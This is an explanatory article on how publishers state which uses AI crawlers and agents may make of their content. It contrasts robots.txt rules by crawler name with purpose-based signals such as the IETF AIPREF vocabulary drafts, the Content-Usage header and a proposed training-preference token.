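# Permissions for AI agents based on intended use instead of agent identity

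## What it means to permit a use instead of an agent

A purpose-based permission for AI agents is a rule about what any AI system may do with somebody's content, data or account, such as "No training; search is fine". The more common identity-based permission allows or blocks systems by name, as in "GPTBot may not enter". Here, "AI agent" broadly means any automated system that uses AI to fetch, process or act on such resources. This includes crawlers, which fetch web pages automatically and in bulk, and an assistant that books a flight for one person. The principal is the person or organisation whose permission is in question. Publishers are the usual example, but a patient is also a principal when a hospital's software reads her records, as is an employer who gives an assistant access to the company mailbox.

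A newspaper with a free website might welcome search engines because they send it readers. It might also be happy for a reader to ask an AI assistant to open an article and explain it, but refuse to let its articles be used for training, which means changing the learned parameters of an AI model. All three preferences are about uses rather than particular companies, but the newspaper's main tool for stating them identifies agents by name.

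### robots.txt and the User-Agent line

That tool is robots.txt, a plain text file that a site places at its top-level address for crawlers to read. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022. This version, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out how a crawler should read the file.

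The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more User-Agent lines, which contain the names of crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines, which contain paths on the site. A crawler follows the rules in the group with its name. If two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so a site can block a whole directory and still allow one article inside it. A crawler that finds no group with its name follows the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group, no rules apply to that crawler.

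Operators choose their crawlers' names themselves, and robots.txt cannot stop a crawler. Its rules, as Koster and colleagues put it, "are not a form of access authorization". The standard does address purpose, but only for human readers. The string that a crawler sends with each request should describe what the crawler is for, and their example includes a link to a web page for this. The Allow and Disallow rules themselves concern fetching. Gary Illyes of Google, one of the standard's co-authors, repeated in a video in October 2026 that the standard covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content afterwards, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes*.

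AI companies have worked around this by giving each purpose its own name. OpenAI lists four. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it, and OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers have submitted. OpenAI treats the settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot as independent, so a site can refuse the first and admit the second. Anthropic has a similar pair in ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot.

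Google went further in September 2023 by introducing Google-Extended, a robots.txt name that no crawler uses and that therefore never appears in a server's log. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, still fetches the page, and Google's systems then check the rules for Google-Extended to see whether they may use the copy for Gemini models. A Disallow line under that name restricts how Google uses the page, even though it is written like a rule about access. This fits poorly with the view that robots.txt covers only crawling.

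With these names the newspaper can write down something close to its wishes:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first group allows search and the reader's assistant, the second blocks training, and the last applies to any agent the newspaper has not anticipated.

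### Where the list of names fails

If a new company sends out a training crawler tomorrow, the newspaper won't have heard of it, so the crawler will fall into that last group, under the asterisk, and may take everything. The newspaper could change the final Allow to Disallow, but that would also exclude the next search engine, along with archives and researchers the newspaper doesn't object to. Neither default matches what the newspaper wants, because its view of a new crawler depends on what the operator intends to do.

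Permissions based on agent identity require someone to keep a list of agents current. According to Nottingham and Krishnan's *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (2026), publishers must consult each AI company to learn how to refuse training, then keep watching for new companies and policy changes at existing ones. The report covers a 2024 meeting that the Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the IETF, held for publishers, AI companies and researchers. A single company can also keep adding agents. Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation lists five additions between October 2025 and March 2026, all programs that fetch pages at a user's request.

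Even Google lists AI crawlers by name for its own site. In November 2026 it rewrote the robots.txt file at google.com to keep AI crawlers out of Google Maps pages. Rijo (2026), in *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*, counted 49 User-Agent lines, up from six. The new group names 41 crawlers and also includes a shared policy token, which names a use where a crawler's name normally goes. Google gave no reason for including both, but it probably did so because no company had yet said it was reading the token. In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 websites, only about 13% had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

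Even if the newspaper had a complete list of crawlers, some of them would serve several uses. Google says it may use the data from one crawl several times to spare sites repeated requests. Google-Extended is meant to separate those uses, but Google decides how they are grouped. The name covers both training Gemini models and grounding in Gemini's apps and developer tools. Grounding means giving a model retrieved content while it answers, without changing its parameters. The newspaper can't refuse one without refusing the other. It may want to refuse only training, because it doesn't object to a reader's assistant consulting an article, and some grounded answers come close to that.

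Google-Extended also has no effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search. Google built a separate switch for those in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. PPC Land reported that Google launched a test version of the switch in June 2026, as the UK's competition authority imposed a binding requirement. Google notes that the switch doesn't affect training. A newspaper that wants Google to use its work only in ordinary search results therefore has to find several controls in different places and learn what each one covers.

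The problem is worse when one organization crawls the web and another trains on the results. Common Crawl publishes a large archive of web pages, and many AI developers have trained on it. A site that wants to prevent this through robots.txt can only block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, which also prevents every other use of the site's pages through the archive. In December 2025, the software vendor BuzzStream found that 75% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked CCBot, while 62% blocked GPTBot, according to figures collected by Rijo. Hazaël-Massieux (2024), in *Managing exposure of Web content to AI systems*, had traced this problem to a design that identifies crawlers but ignores the systems they feed, and participants at the 2024 workshop called it "collateral damage".

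The method works even less well for assistants that act for a user, because one name covers whatever people ask for. In March 2026 Google began to roll out Google-Agent, the name under which agents on its servers browse the web and, as Google puts it, perform actions upon user request. In one morning, one person might have it open the newspaper's lead story and explain a court ruling, another might have it fill in the subscription form, and a third might have it copy two hundred articles into a spreadsheet for a model that his firm is training. The newspaper would welcome the first two visits and refuse the third, but all three arrive under the same name.

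The newspaper also can't count on robots.txt to control such visits. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. OpenAI used to list ChatGPT-User among the names that a site could manage through robots.txt, but it removed that wording in December 2025, PPC Land reported, and now warns that the rules may not apply. The newspaper's rule for ChatGPT-User lost most of its effect even though the newspaper hadn't changed it, because the operator decides what the name stands for.

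Better naming could fix some of these failures more fully than others. Someone could maintain a shared list of training crawlers and sell or give it to publishers. Operators could run a separate crawler for each use, though this would increase traffic for everyone. But an agent that takes on a new task every hour would need a new name every hour, and a name like "Google-Agent-summarising-for-a-reader" is already a declared purpose (the use that an operator says it intends) with a company's name in front.

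### What a name can do that a purpose cannot

Sites still have good reason to rely on names, because a site can check an agent's name before sending it anything. The User-Agent string alone proves little, since any program can send the word "Googlebot". But Google and OpenAI publish the network addresses their crawlers use, so a server can check a request's address against the published list and reject impostors. Some of Google's agents have also begun to identify themselves cryptographically. The newspaper's server can therefore refuse to send GPTBot the article, and its log will show any request GPTBot makes for a forbidden page.

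Unlike an agent's identity, a purpose cannot be checked when a request arrives, because it concerns what happens later on someone else's machines. An operator may honestly declare "search", keep the copy, and decide a year later to train on it. The actual use then differs from the declared purpose, though the operator has sent no new request to the newspaper's server. Nottingham and Krishnan record that publishers could not monitor whether anyone complied with their preferences, and workshop participants complained about this more than about any other source of distrust.

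This is a serious objection to purpose-based rules, but it also applies to the newspaper's list of names. Authentication establishes that a request comes from OAI-SearchBot, but the newspaper has to rely on OpenAI to keep the article out of a training set. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site admits both crawlers, so it has to sort the copies by permitted use after they arrive. When operators use different crawler names for different purposes, a rule that admits one name and refuses another is in effect a purpose-based permission, and it depends on the same good faith. Authentication has its full value only when the newspaper wants to keep a company out altogether.

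A permission can specify both identity and purpose, as when a publisher lets one authenticated company in for search only. Doty, Null and Knodel, in *Position paper for IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, asked for a mechanism that could address "the purpose as well as the agent". How far such a permission can rely on purpose is still an open question.

### Six stages for a permission by use

For a statement like "no training" to have any effect, people have to settle what it means (define), join it to the content (attach), judge particular acts against it (test), keep the recipient's later handling within it (control), notice breaches (detect) and make them costly (sanction). A rule by name passes through the same stages, mostly with much less effort:

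| Stage | "GPTBot may not enter" | "No training" |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Write down a name | Agree on a meaning of "training" that publishers and developers share |
| Attach | Put one file on the site | Keep the statement with every copy of the article, including copies on other sites |
| Test | Compare two strings of letters | Decide whether a given act, such as tuning a search engine's ranking model on the article, is training |
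| Control | Refuse the request at the server | Keep the article out of training sets for as long as the recipient holds a copy |
| Detect | Read the server's log | Find evidence in systems that the newspaper can't inspect |
| Sanction | Block the sender's addresses | Rely on contract, copyright, data protection law or the operator's reputation |

The stages depend on one another, because a court can't punish a breach that nobody noticed, and nobody can notice a breach of a term that has no settled meaning. Even the first stage, settling what the terms mean, is difficult. The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 to standardise statements of preference about AI. Within the year, participants had objected that a preference about "AI" as such made little sense because, as the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) puts it, "AI is at its heart a technique,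 not a purpose". A search engine uses AI at many points between the crawl and the page of links, so a newspaper that welcomes search has already accepted a good deal of AI, perhaps without knowing it.

The working group is defining only uses and how to attach them to content. Its charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, puts technical enforcement, the authentication of crawlers and the auditing of AI training out of scope. The group is writing a vocabulary for preference signals, which are machine-readable statements of allowed and refused uses that cannot enforce themselves. It first planned to finish in September 2025 and later moved the date to August 2026. In November 2026, Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, found the group close to agreement on "AI training" and "search", but still arguing over what to call everything else.

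## Defining the uses: training, search, grounding and the disputed border between them

The IETF's AI Preferences group, AIPREF for short, published nine versions of its vocabulary between May 2025 and September 2026. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, edit the document. All nine versions are Internet-Drafts, working papers that nobody has to follow, and the newest opens with a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus. The list of uses kept changing:

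| Version | Date | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| vocab-00 | May 2025 | Text and data mining; AI training; generative AI training |
| vocab-02 | July 2025 | Automated processing; AI training; generative AI training; AI use; search |
| vocab-03 | September 2025 | Automated processing; AI training; generative AI training; search |
| Zürich proposal | October 2025 | Foundation model production; AI output; search |
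| vocab-05 | December 2025 | Foundation model production; search |
| vocab-06 and vocab-07 | April and August 2026 | AI model training; search |
| vocab-08 | September 2026 | AI training; AI use; search |

Most of the group accepts that a publisher should be able to refuse training and still appear in search results. Its members have long disagreed about a use that falls between the two, when a trained model reads an article to answer someone's question.

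### Categories inside categories

In *Proposal for an Opt-Out Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), the broadest category was text and data mining, a term from European copyright law for the automated analysis of text and data. It included AI training, which in turn included generative AI training. By July the broadest category was called automated processing. A preference about one category also applied to the narrower ones inside it, unless the publisher stated a different preference for them. Under the rules set out that September in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), a site could write `train-ai=y, train-genai=n` to let a developer train a spam filter on its articles but not a chatbot.

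In June 2025, Suresh Krishnan, one of the group's two chairs, pointed out that the outermost category lets cautious publishers refuse everything and then allow only the uses they fully understand (IETF, *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*, 2025).

The July version also contained "AI use", which meant using an asset (a file or a stream of data) as input to a trained model. Examples include a chatbot that reads an article before answering, a translation tool, and a program that describes a photograph to a blind visitor. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) recounts that opponents feared site owners would gain control over interactions that copyright had never let them control, especially if a legislature later made the preferences binding. Publishers answered that they very much wanted to control this use. Many of them thought the damage from training was already done,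 but still saw some leverage over what trained models do with new articles.

On 8 August the chairs said they saw no path to agreement and told the editors to take AI use out. Open Future predicted that publishers would respond by refusing all automated processing except search, a much less specific statement than the group had wanted to encourage.

### The turn to outputs in Zürich

The September draft then drew the objection that AI is a technique, not a purpose, and the group met in Zürich to start again on the categories. Until then it had sorted uses by how content enters a system, either during training or afterwards as input to the finished model. AI developers that also run search engines wanted to sort them by what the user sees, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). The same index and models may produce both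 a list of links that sends readers to a newspaper's site and a written answer that may make the visit unnecessary.

The group drafted a category called AI output, which covered any use of an asset in an AI-based system to generate what that system presents to its clients. Search became a special case in which the output also had to link to the source and could show only verbatim excerpts. A publisher could now object to summaries without taking a position on how a search engine ranks pages.

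During the meeting, participants noticed that permission to search is of little use if the search engine may not train on the pages, and a search provider's representatives confirmed that ordinary search now depends heavily on such training. The group therefore extended both output categories to include whatever training the output required. This solved the search engines' problem but made the distinction between training and use, on which the earlier drafts had relied, less clear.

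Published IETF minutes of a November 2025 discussion record a poor reception. Bradley Silver of the media company Advance objected that publishers couldn't make an informed choice, since they wouldn't know how much training they would permit by saying yes to search. Participants couldn't settle who the "client" was when one automated system hands an article to another, which hands it to a third. Ted Hardie asked what would change if the group removed "AI" from the definition, because someone who publishes prices may not care how a price comparison site works. Several people found it confusing to put search, which publishers mostly allow, in a category they mostly refuse. Thomson agreed during the discussion to separate them.

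### What the editors took out, and what came back

The version Keller and Thomson (2025) published on 1 December 2025 no longer included AI output or the outermost category, leaving only foundation model production and search. In March 2026 the chairs told other IETF participants that they had removed many of the contentious terms and were trying to finish a minimum viable product, according to minutes from the IETF (2026).

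That spring the group worked on how to define the two remaining uses. It dropped "foundation model" and "large" because nobody could agree where large begins. One participant in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) warned against counting parameters, since researchers keep making smaller models more capable. He suggested asking whether a model's weights change, which later became the test. At a meeting in Toronto in April, 75% of those polled wanted to drop "verbatim" from the search definition so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud.

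The Toronto participants also preferred a definition of training that covered AI models in general because, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), a narrower definition would let a developer train a model for a non-generative purpose and later use it to generate text. But the version Keller and Thomson (2026) published later that month covered only models that "can generate content". In August Keller and Thomson (2026) replaced "can generate" with "is used to generate" and dropped the nesting rules.

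This August draft, vocab-07, had two categories, AI model training and search. A newspaper that wanted to refuse grounding had no term for it and no wider category to refuse instead. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation whose representative had been in Toronto, had already written that the group couldn't finish the vocabulary without a term for AI input. In May, EDRLab's Laurent Le Meur tried to restart that discussion with a proposal on grounding, announced to the group behind a European opt-out protocol (Le Meur, 2026). In mid-September, vocab-08 restored AI use in a narrower form.

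### The three definitions, clause by clause

vocab-08 (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training as "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model." Modifying learned parameters includes the initial training run and most later adjustment. A model is "generative" because of what people use it for, or make it available for, not because of what it can do. The definition excludes models for classification, ranking or scoring, even if they write out reasons for their results. A developer may therefore train a spam filter on the newspaper's articles despite `train-ai=n`. The Toronto worry about a later change of plan applies here too, because the model's use may not be settled when training takes place.

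AI use means using an asset "as input to a generative AI model" "where the asset is ...". This is narrower than the July 2025 version because it leaves out non-generative models and material that users supply themselves. It also excludes anything that counts as AI training. The editors say that their categories describe observable outcomes, but this one describes an input, so it applies whether the model uses the page to write a summary that replaces the article or to fill in the newspaper's subscription form.

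A use counts as search only if the asset is in an application whose primary purpose is "to select assets and direct users to the location of those assets". When the application shows the asset, it must link to where the asset was found, and any excerpt must help users judge whether the result is relevant. The application may translate or transcribe titles and excerpts to make them accessible, but using the asset to generate summaries does not count as search.

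Then comes the concession from Zürich. Permission for search includes any internal processing, including the training of AI models, provided that the models and their outputs serve only a search application of this kind. Search also overrides the other two categories. Suppose the newspaper writes:

```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

A search company may still train a model, even a generative one, on the newspaper's articles if it uses the model only to find, rank and present links. If the company later uses that model to run a chatbot, it has broken the condition on which it was allowed to train, but the articles have already shaped the model's parameters. Participants in Toronto saw this risk and insisted on tying the training to the search service. The definition does so, but it depends on how the company uses the model for as long as the company keeps it.

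The override also protects a site that writes only `train-ai=n`. Such a site has stated no preference about search, so its refusal doesn't apply to the ranking models that help people find it. The chairs had wanted a search category so that people who opted out of AI wouldn't accidentally disappear from search results.

### Hard cases

An AI overview at the top of a results page usually has links, but it isn't search under vocab-08 because it is a summary. It is AI use, because the model that writes it takes the article as input without the user having supplied it. The newspaper can therefore refuse it and still appear in the list of links underneath. Under vocab-07, the overview fell outside search, and no other category covered it. Excerpts are harder to classify. A search engine could answer a question by quoting the one sentence that contains the answer, which would help the user judge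 relevance but also remove any reason to click. The definition sets no limit on length, and Thomson had conceded in November that an excerpt could be the entire work.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of material, is AI training if the model is generative. Silver had asked in November for a separate category, because a set of medical journals may be worth far more to someone adapting a model for doctors than it was as a small part of the original training data. No draft has included one. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters frozen and trains a small set of added ones. A lawyer might argue that this doesn't "modify" the model's learned parameters. In Toronto the group had agreed to avoid the words "weights" and "parameters" to prevent such loopholes, and participants discussed a note stating that LoRA counts as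 training. The word "parameters" returned in August without the note. Still, the added parameters are surely part of the adapted model, and most readers would call the process training.

A stored index for grounding falls into a gap between the definitions. A chatbot company might copy the newspaper's site every night, cut the articles into passages and store a numerical representation of each, so that the chatbot can quickly find relevant ones. The model that computes these representations generates no content, so this step is neither AI training nor AI use. It isn't search either if the index serves only a chatbot that writes answers. Read literally, `ai-use=n` applies only once the chatbot retrieves and reads a passage, so the company can hold an index of the whole newspaper without violating any stated preference. The Toronto participants agreed that the training preference also applies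 if the company trains on its users' conversations about the articles.

The editors have not fully settled when AI use applies to an assistant that reads a page for its user. If a reader copies an article's text into a chatbot, she has provided it directly, and AI use doesn't apply. If she asks for a good explanation of a court ruling and the assistant chooses the newspaper's article, AI use does apply. If she pastes a link, the answer depends on whether "directly" includes references such as web addresses, which a note in vocab-08 identifies as an open issue.

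The effect of a refusal depends on that one word. If a link doesn't count, a newspaper that refuses AI overviews also turns away a reader who asks her assistant to explain an article she has found, though the newspaper in the earlier example would welcome that visit. If a link does count, people can get around the refusal by pasting links, as some participants in Toronto complained. Neither reading helps the man who has an agent copy two hundred articles for his firm's model, because modifying a generative model is AI training no matter who supplied the articles.

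EDRLab found the same split in existing products. Adobe's Firefly, an image generator for professionals, checks the preferences attached to material its users provide, because its customers want commercially safe output. EDRLab thought it would be "a nightmare" if a translation tool for personal use did the same.

### Who wants the lines where

Publishers want to be able to allow search safely while having the option to refuse grounded answers, mostly because they are losing readers. In Toronto they presented figures suggesting that crawling for grounded answers is replacing search traffic and sharply reducing referrals to small sites. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes" that a model had stitched together and credited to them.

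*Vocabulary For Expressing AI Substitutive Usage* (Silver, 2025) is the most careful publisher proposal. It would let a publisher refuse the use of its work as model input where the output incorporates, summarises, aggregates or reproduces the work, including elements of its style. End users who summarise a lawfully acquired copy are exempt. This category is closer to what publishers object to than the AI use category in vocab-08, since it would usually exclude an agent that only fills in a form. But it is still broad, because it covers elements of style, which copyright doesn't generally protect. Advocates for the public also replied in November that competition between works has social value too.

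Search and AI companies would rather have rules about how content is displayed than about how their systems process it. *A Vocabulary for Controlling Usage of Content* (Madhavan, Canel and colleagues, 2026), a rival draft from Microsoft, proposes a vocabulary for content that search and AI crawlers collect, and the group lists it as a candidate for adoption. One practical reason for the companies' position, raised by a participant in March, is that "classic" and "AI" search now differ only in their output. He didn't expect companies to maintain an outdated second system to honour a preference, and thought they would stop indexing the content instead. According to EDRLab, dominant search engines already claim that a site which allows search but refuses AI input will drop out of the index. If so, even a correct definition of the distinction publishers fought for could be of little use to them,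 because applying it would remove their sites from search.

Some AI developers wanted the first version to cover only training. Open Future noted that this suits them commercially, but others also distrust a category for AI use. Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) wrote *AI Preferences Signaling* from the perspective of end users and archives; Bailey works at the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages. They argue that limits on what trained models may read would harm people who use AI to translate, summarise or describe a page for them. A large platform would also be stating preferences for millions of people whose work it hosts but doesn't own. And a small developer without lawyers is more likely than Google to give up a lawful use because a signal seems to forbid it.

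Archives and libraries also wanted a written list of reasons for which someone might ignore a preference. The drafts included one until December 2025, with examples such as making captions for deaf users or preserving historical web collections. Bailey argued in Toronto that cautious institutions need such a list. Opponents thought that a technical standards body shouldn't write exceptions. The April draft kept only a sentence about the public interest, which was gone by August. The current text explicitly leaves open which situations might justify ignoring a preference. The advocates of end users lost the list but won the exemption for material that users provide directly, subject to the argument about links.

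### Three other vocabularies

Publishers could label permitted uses without waiting for AIPREF. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, published its Content Signals in September 2025, with the labels `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train`, according to *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026), a Japanese guide to the AIPREF drafts. Open Future took the similarity between these labels and the three Zürich categories as a sign that both might match what site owners want. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format for machine-readable licence terms, separates `ai-input` from `ai-index`.

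The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) comes from a community group at the web standards body W3C. Its main flag, `tdm-reservation`, lets a content owner reserve the rights to text and data mining. A message to the group's mailing list stresses that reserving these rights is not a refusal. The owner may be happy to sell a licence, and a second term, `tdm-policy`, links to a file that explains how to get one.

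| Vocabulary | Terms | Where a grounded answer falls | What the publisher states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPREF, vocab-08 | `train-ai`, `ai-use`, `search` | `ai-use`, unless the user directly provided the article | A preference for or against each use |
| Content Signals | `ai-train`, `ai-input`, `search` | `ai-input` | A preference for or against each use |
| RSL | `ai-input` and `ai-index`, among others | `ai-input`, with a separate term for indexing | Licence terms for each use |
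| TDMRep | `tdm-reservation`, `tdm-policy` | No term of its own | Rights reserved, with a link to licence terms |

RSL's extra term may help with the stored index, because it at least lets a publisher address indexing for AI separately from the answer. TDMRep can't distinguish the uses until someone supplies a vocabulary for them, and its maintainers are waiting for AIPREF to do so. The similar labels in the first two rows don't guarantee similar meanings. Only AIPREF's definition explicitly exempts what "the user" provides, and the whole dispute over links depends on that exemption.

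### Few categories or many

Early in 2025, the group had proposals at both extremes among those submitted to the IETF. *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025) offered a format as brief as `ai=n,search=y`. *AIPREF Vocab* (2025) would have let publishers state permissions, the scope of use and how long a developer may retain the data.

Anyone can fill in the short one, which matters because many of the people who state preferences will be running a recipe site or a fan fiction archive in their spare time. Hardie wanted short, crisp words for what these people care about, such as whether a visitor gets a citation, an answer or a conversation. A travel blogger in the group liked the Zürich definition of search because he could explain it to his friends. But familiar words also mislead people. During the Zürich meeting the group called the search category "Lederhosen", because some members feared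 that everyone would read their own meaning into "search". In the mailing-list thread *-04 drafts for evaluation*, a participant who had spent two years learning AI terms took "production" in "foundation model production" to mean a stage after training.

A small vocabulary also leaves more uses uncovered. With three categories, each allowed, refused or not mentioned, a publisher can make 27 different statements, but none of them covers a use outside all three categories. The old outermost category was broad enough to cover such uses. According to slides that the IETF published after Zürich, a top-level category would cover unexpected uses but have unintended consequences. Vocab-08 leaves the gaps and treats a missing preference as "unknown", without specifying what developers should assume.

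The newspaper wants to allow search and the reader's assistant, and to refuse training and AI overviews. It can express all four preferences in Vocab-08 only if pasting a link counts as providing the article directly. Otherwise `ai-use` covers both the assistant and the overview, so the newspaper has to allow both or refuse both. A separate term for reading on a user's behalf would fix this, but somebody would have to define it, and developers would have to classify their systems by it. Vocab-08 lets others add categories later, provided that each addition goes through the IETF's standards process and specifies which category applies where two overlap.

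## Attaching a permitted use to content

A newspaper that has chosen `train-ai=n, search=y` from the AIPREF vocabulary still has to attach those terms to its articles where a crawler will look. The working group covers this in a separate draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), which describes two methods: a header that the server sends with each page, and an extra line in robots.txt.

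### The header and the line

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and crawlers use to request pages. Before the page itself, a server sends a few lines of information that readers never see, and Content-Usage would be one of them:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

A recipient checks each category separately, treating a use marked `y` as allowed, a use marked `n` as disallowed, and a use the header doesn't mention as unknown. A developer who reads this header learns that the newspaper allows search and disallows training, but its preference about AI use is unknown.

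In robots.txt, a Content-Usage line goes inside an ordinary group. Suppose the newspaper wants to keep crawlers out of its drafts and doesn't mind if companies train on its press kit:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /press-kit/ train-ai=y, search=y
```

A crawler first uses the Allow and Disallow lines to decide whether it may fetch a page, then uses the Content-Usage lines to find out which uses the newspaper accepts. In both steps, the longest matching path applies. A story at `/news/ruling` matches only the general Content-Usage line, so training on it is disallowed. The logo at `/press-kit/logo` also matches the longer path, so training on it is allowed. The press kit line has to repeat `search=y` because it replaces the general line for those pages, and the preference about search would otherwise become unknown.

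Pages under `/drafts/` have no usage preferences, because Illyes and Thomson apply preferences only to pages that a crawler may fetch. So if the newspaper only blocks GPTBot, it hasn't stated any preference about a copy that OpenAI gets from somewhere else.

The newspaper also still needs its list of names when it uses the Content-Usage line. A crawler reads only the group with its own name, if there is one. The newspaper's original file had a group for Googlebot and OAI-SearchBot, among others, so neither would read a Content-Usage line under the asterisk. The newspaper would have to copy the line into every group whose crawlers it admits, but it could then set different rules for different crawlers. In one of Illyes and Thomson's examples, a site refuses training to everyone except a crawler called ExampleBot. Doty and colleagues had asked for this combination of agent and purpose.

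The header avoids the problem with groups because the server can send it to everyone. It also reaches assistants that fetch a page for a user without reading robots.txt, although it can't make them comply. But somebody has to configure the server to send it, while anyone who can upload a text file can edit robots.txt.

A new preference doesn't apply to copies a crawler has already made. A crawler follows the version of robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page, and it may rely on a stored version for up to 24 hours. If the newspaper adds a refusal today, it applies to an article only after the crawler has read the new file and then fetched the article again. A company that already holds a ten-year-old story may never have a reason to fetch it again.

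### When two statements disagree

A page can have both a header and a line in robots.txt, and the two may conflict. Suppose the newspaper's web team refuses training across the whole site, but the health desk wants chatbots to learn from and cite its guide to vaccines, so it asks a developer to send `Content-Usage: train-ai=y, ai-use=y` with that page.

| Use | robots.txt | Header | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
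| AI training | Refused | Allowed | Disallowed |
| AI use | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search | Allowed | Not mentioned | Allowed |

Illyes and Thomson refer such conflicts to the vocabulary draft, whose rule astral100 sums up as "most-restrictive-wins" in a blog post about the two drafts. A use is refused if any statement refuses it, and a statement that doesn't mention the use has no effect on it.

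The health desk therefore can't get what it wants with a header. It has to ask the web team for a Content-Usage line with a longer path, because path matching selects a single line before any conflict can arise. If two Content-Usage lines have the same path and disagree, they count as separate statements and the stricter one applies. By contrast, a tie between Allow and Disallow lines lets the crawler in.

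The strict rule makes sense when several people have a stake in the same page. If a photographer refuses training in her picture's metadata, a newspaper that prints the picture can't override her refusal by allowing training. But the rule also gives a veto to anyone who can attach a statement. If a blogging platform refuses training for every site it hosts, a blogger there can't opt back in for her own posts. A developer also may not know who refused, because a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, according to the IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026).

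### A name that stands for a use

So far hardly anyone uses either carrier. The attachment draft expired in May 2026, and in August *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page by Lumar, which sells website audits, listed no deployments beyond the authors' own demos. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that Google's robots.txt parser, the program that reads the file, drops lines it doesn't recognise. A Content-Usage line has no effect on a company's crawlers until the company updates such a parser.

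An Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a way around this on 30 October 2026. His draft puts a policy token where a crawler's name normally stands:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Under this name, Disallow expresses a preference against training, and Allow expresses one for it. Paths work as usual in robots.txt, so the site's rules express a preference against training on everything except the press kit.

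Existing parsers can read this group because it uses no new syntax. A parser takes a crawler's name and a path, finds the group with that name and returns a yes or a no. To look up the training preference, a company can run the same program again with `__usage_ai-training` as the name. This name is valid under the robots.txt standard, which allows only letters, hyphens and underscores. Google-Extended already works this way for one company. The company still has to store the answer with its copy of the page and filter its training data accordingly, which is much harder than reading the file.

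A crawler that finds no group with its name falls back on the asterisk group, but the token never does. If it did, companies could read the `Allow: /` in the newspaper's old file as consent to training, when the newspaper wrote that line under the asterisk to admit crawlers it hadn't heard of. Under Kelley's rule, a file without a group for the token expresses no preference about training. As he noted, no robots.txt file had such a group when he submitted the draft.

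The token also doesn't affect fetching. Whether GPTBot may request an article still depends on the group for GPTBot, or on the asterisk group if there isn't one. A training crawler that obeys the token may still request every page of the site, so the newspaper still pays for the traffic and the company still gets a copy. To prevent that, the newspaper has to disallow the crawler by name or block it at the server.

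*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Kelley wanted sites to be able to state a preference without restating their existing rules. The newspaper would write one group for the token and leave the rest of its file alone, which is an advantage over the Content-Usage line. However, it could not make an exception for ExampleBot, because a group for the token applies to every company that reads it.

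### What the companies promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the day of Kelley's submission that they would honour the token, although none of them did so yet.

| Company | Start | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini's apps and developer tools, unless the site also names Google-Extended |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training, with a separate setting for grounding |
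| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | No date | No separate statement; Kelley's draft uses AIPREF's definition of AI training |

Cooper and TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* both include Anthropic among the companies that announced plans to support the token, but Sasson wrote that Anthropic had announced nothing as of 30 October. They seem to disagree mainly about what counts as an announcement. The other three companies published posts on their own sites, whereas Anthropic's commitment came in Kelley's message to the working group's mailing list. He wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", as Rijo reports, but he didn't say when it would go live. So Anthropic wasn't yet honouring the token. Cooper's statement that all four had committed to deploying it by 2027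 goes further than Kelley's message.

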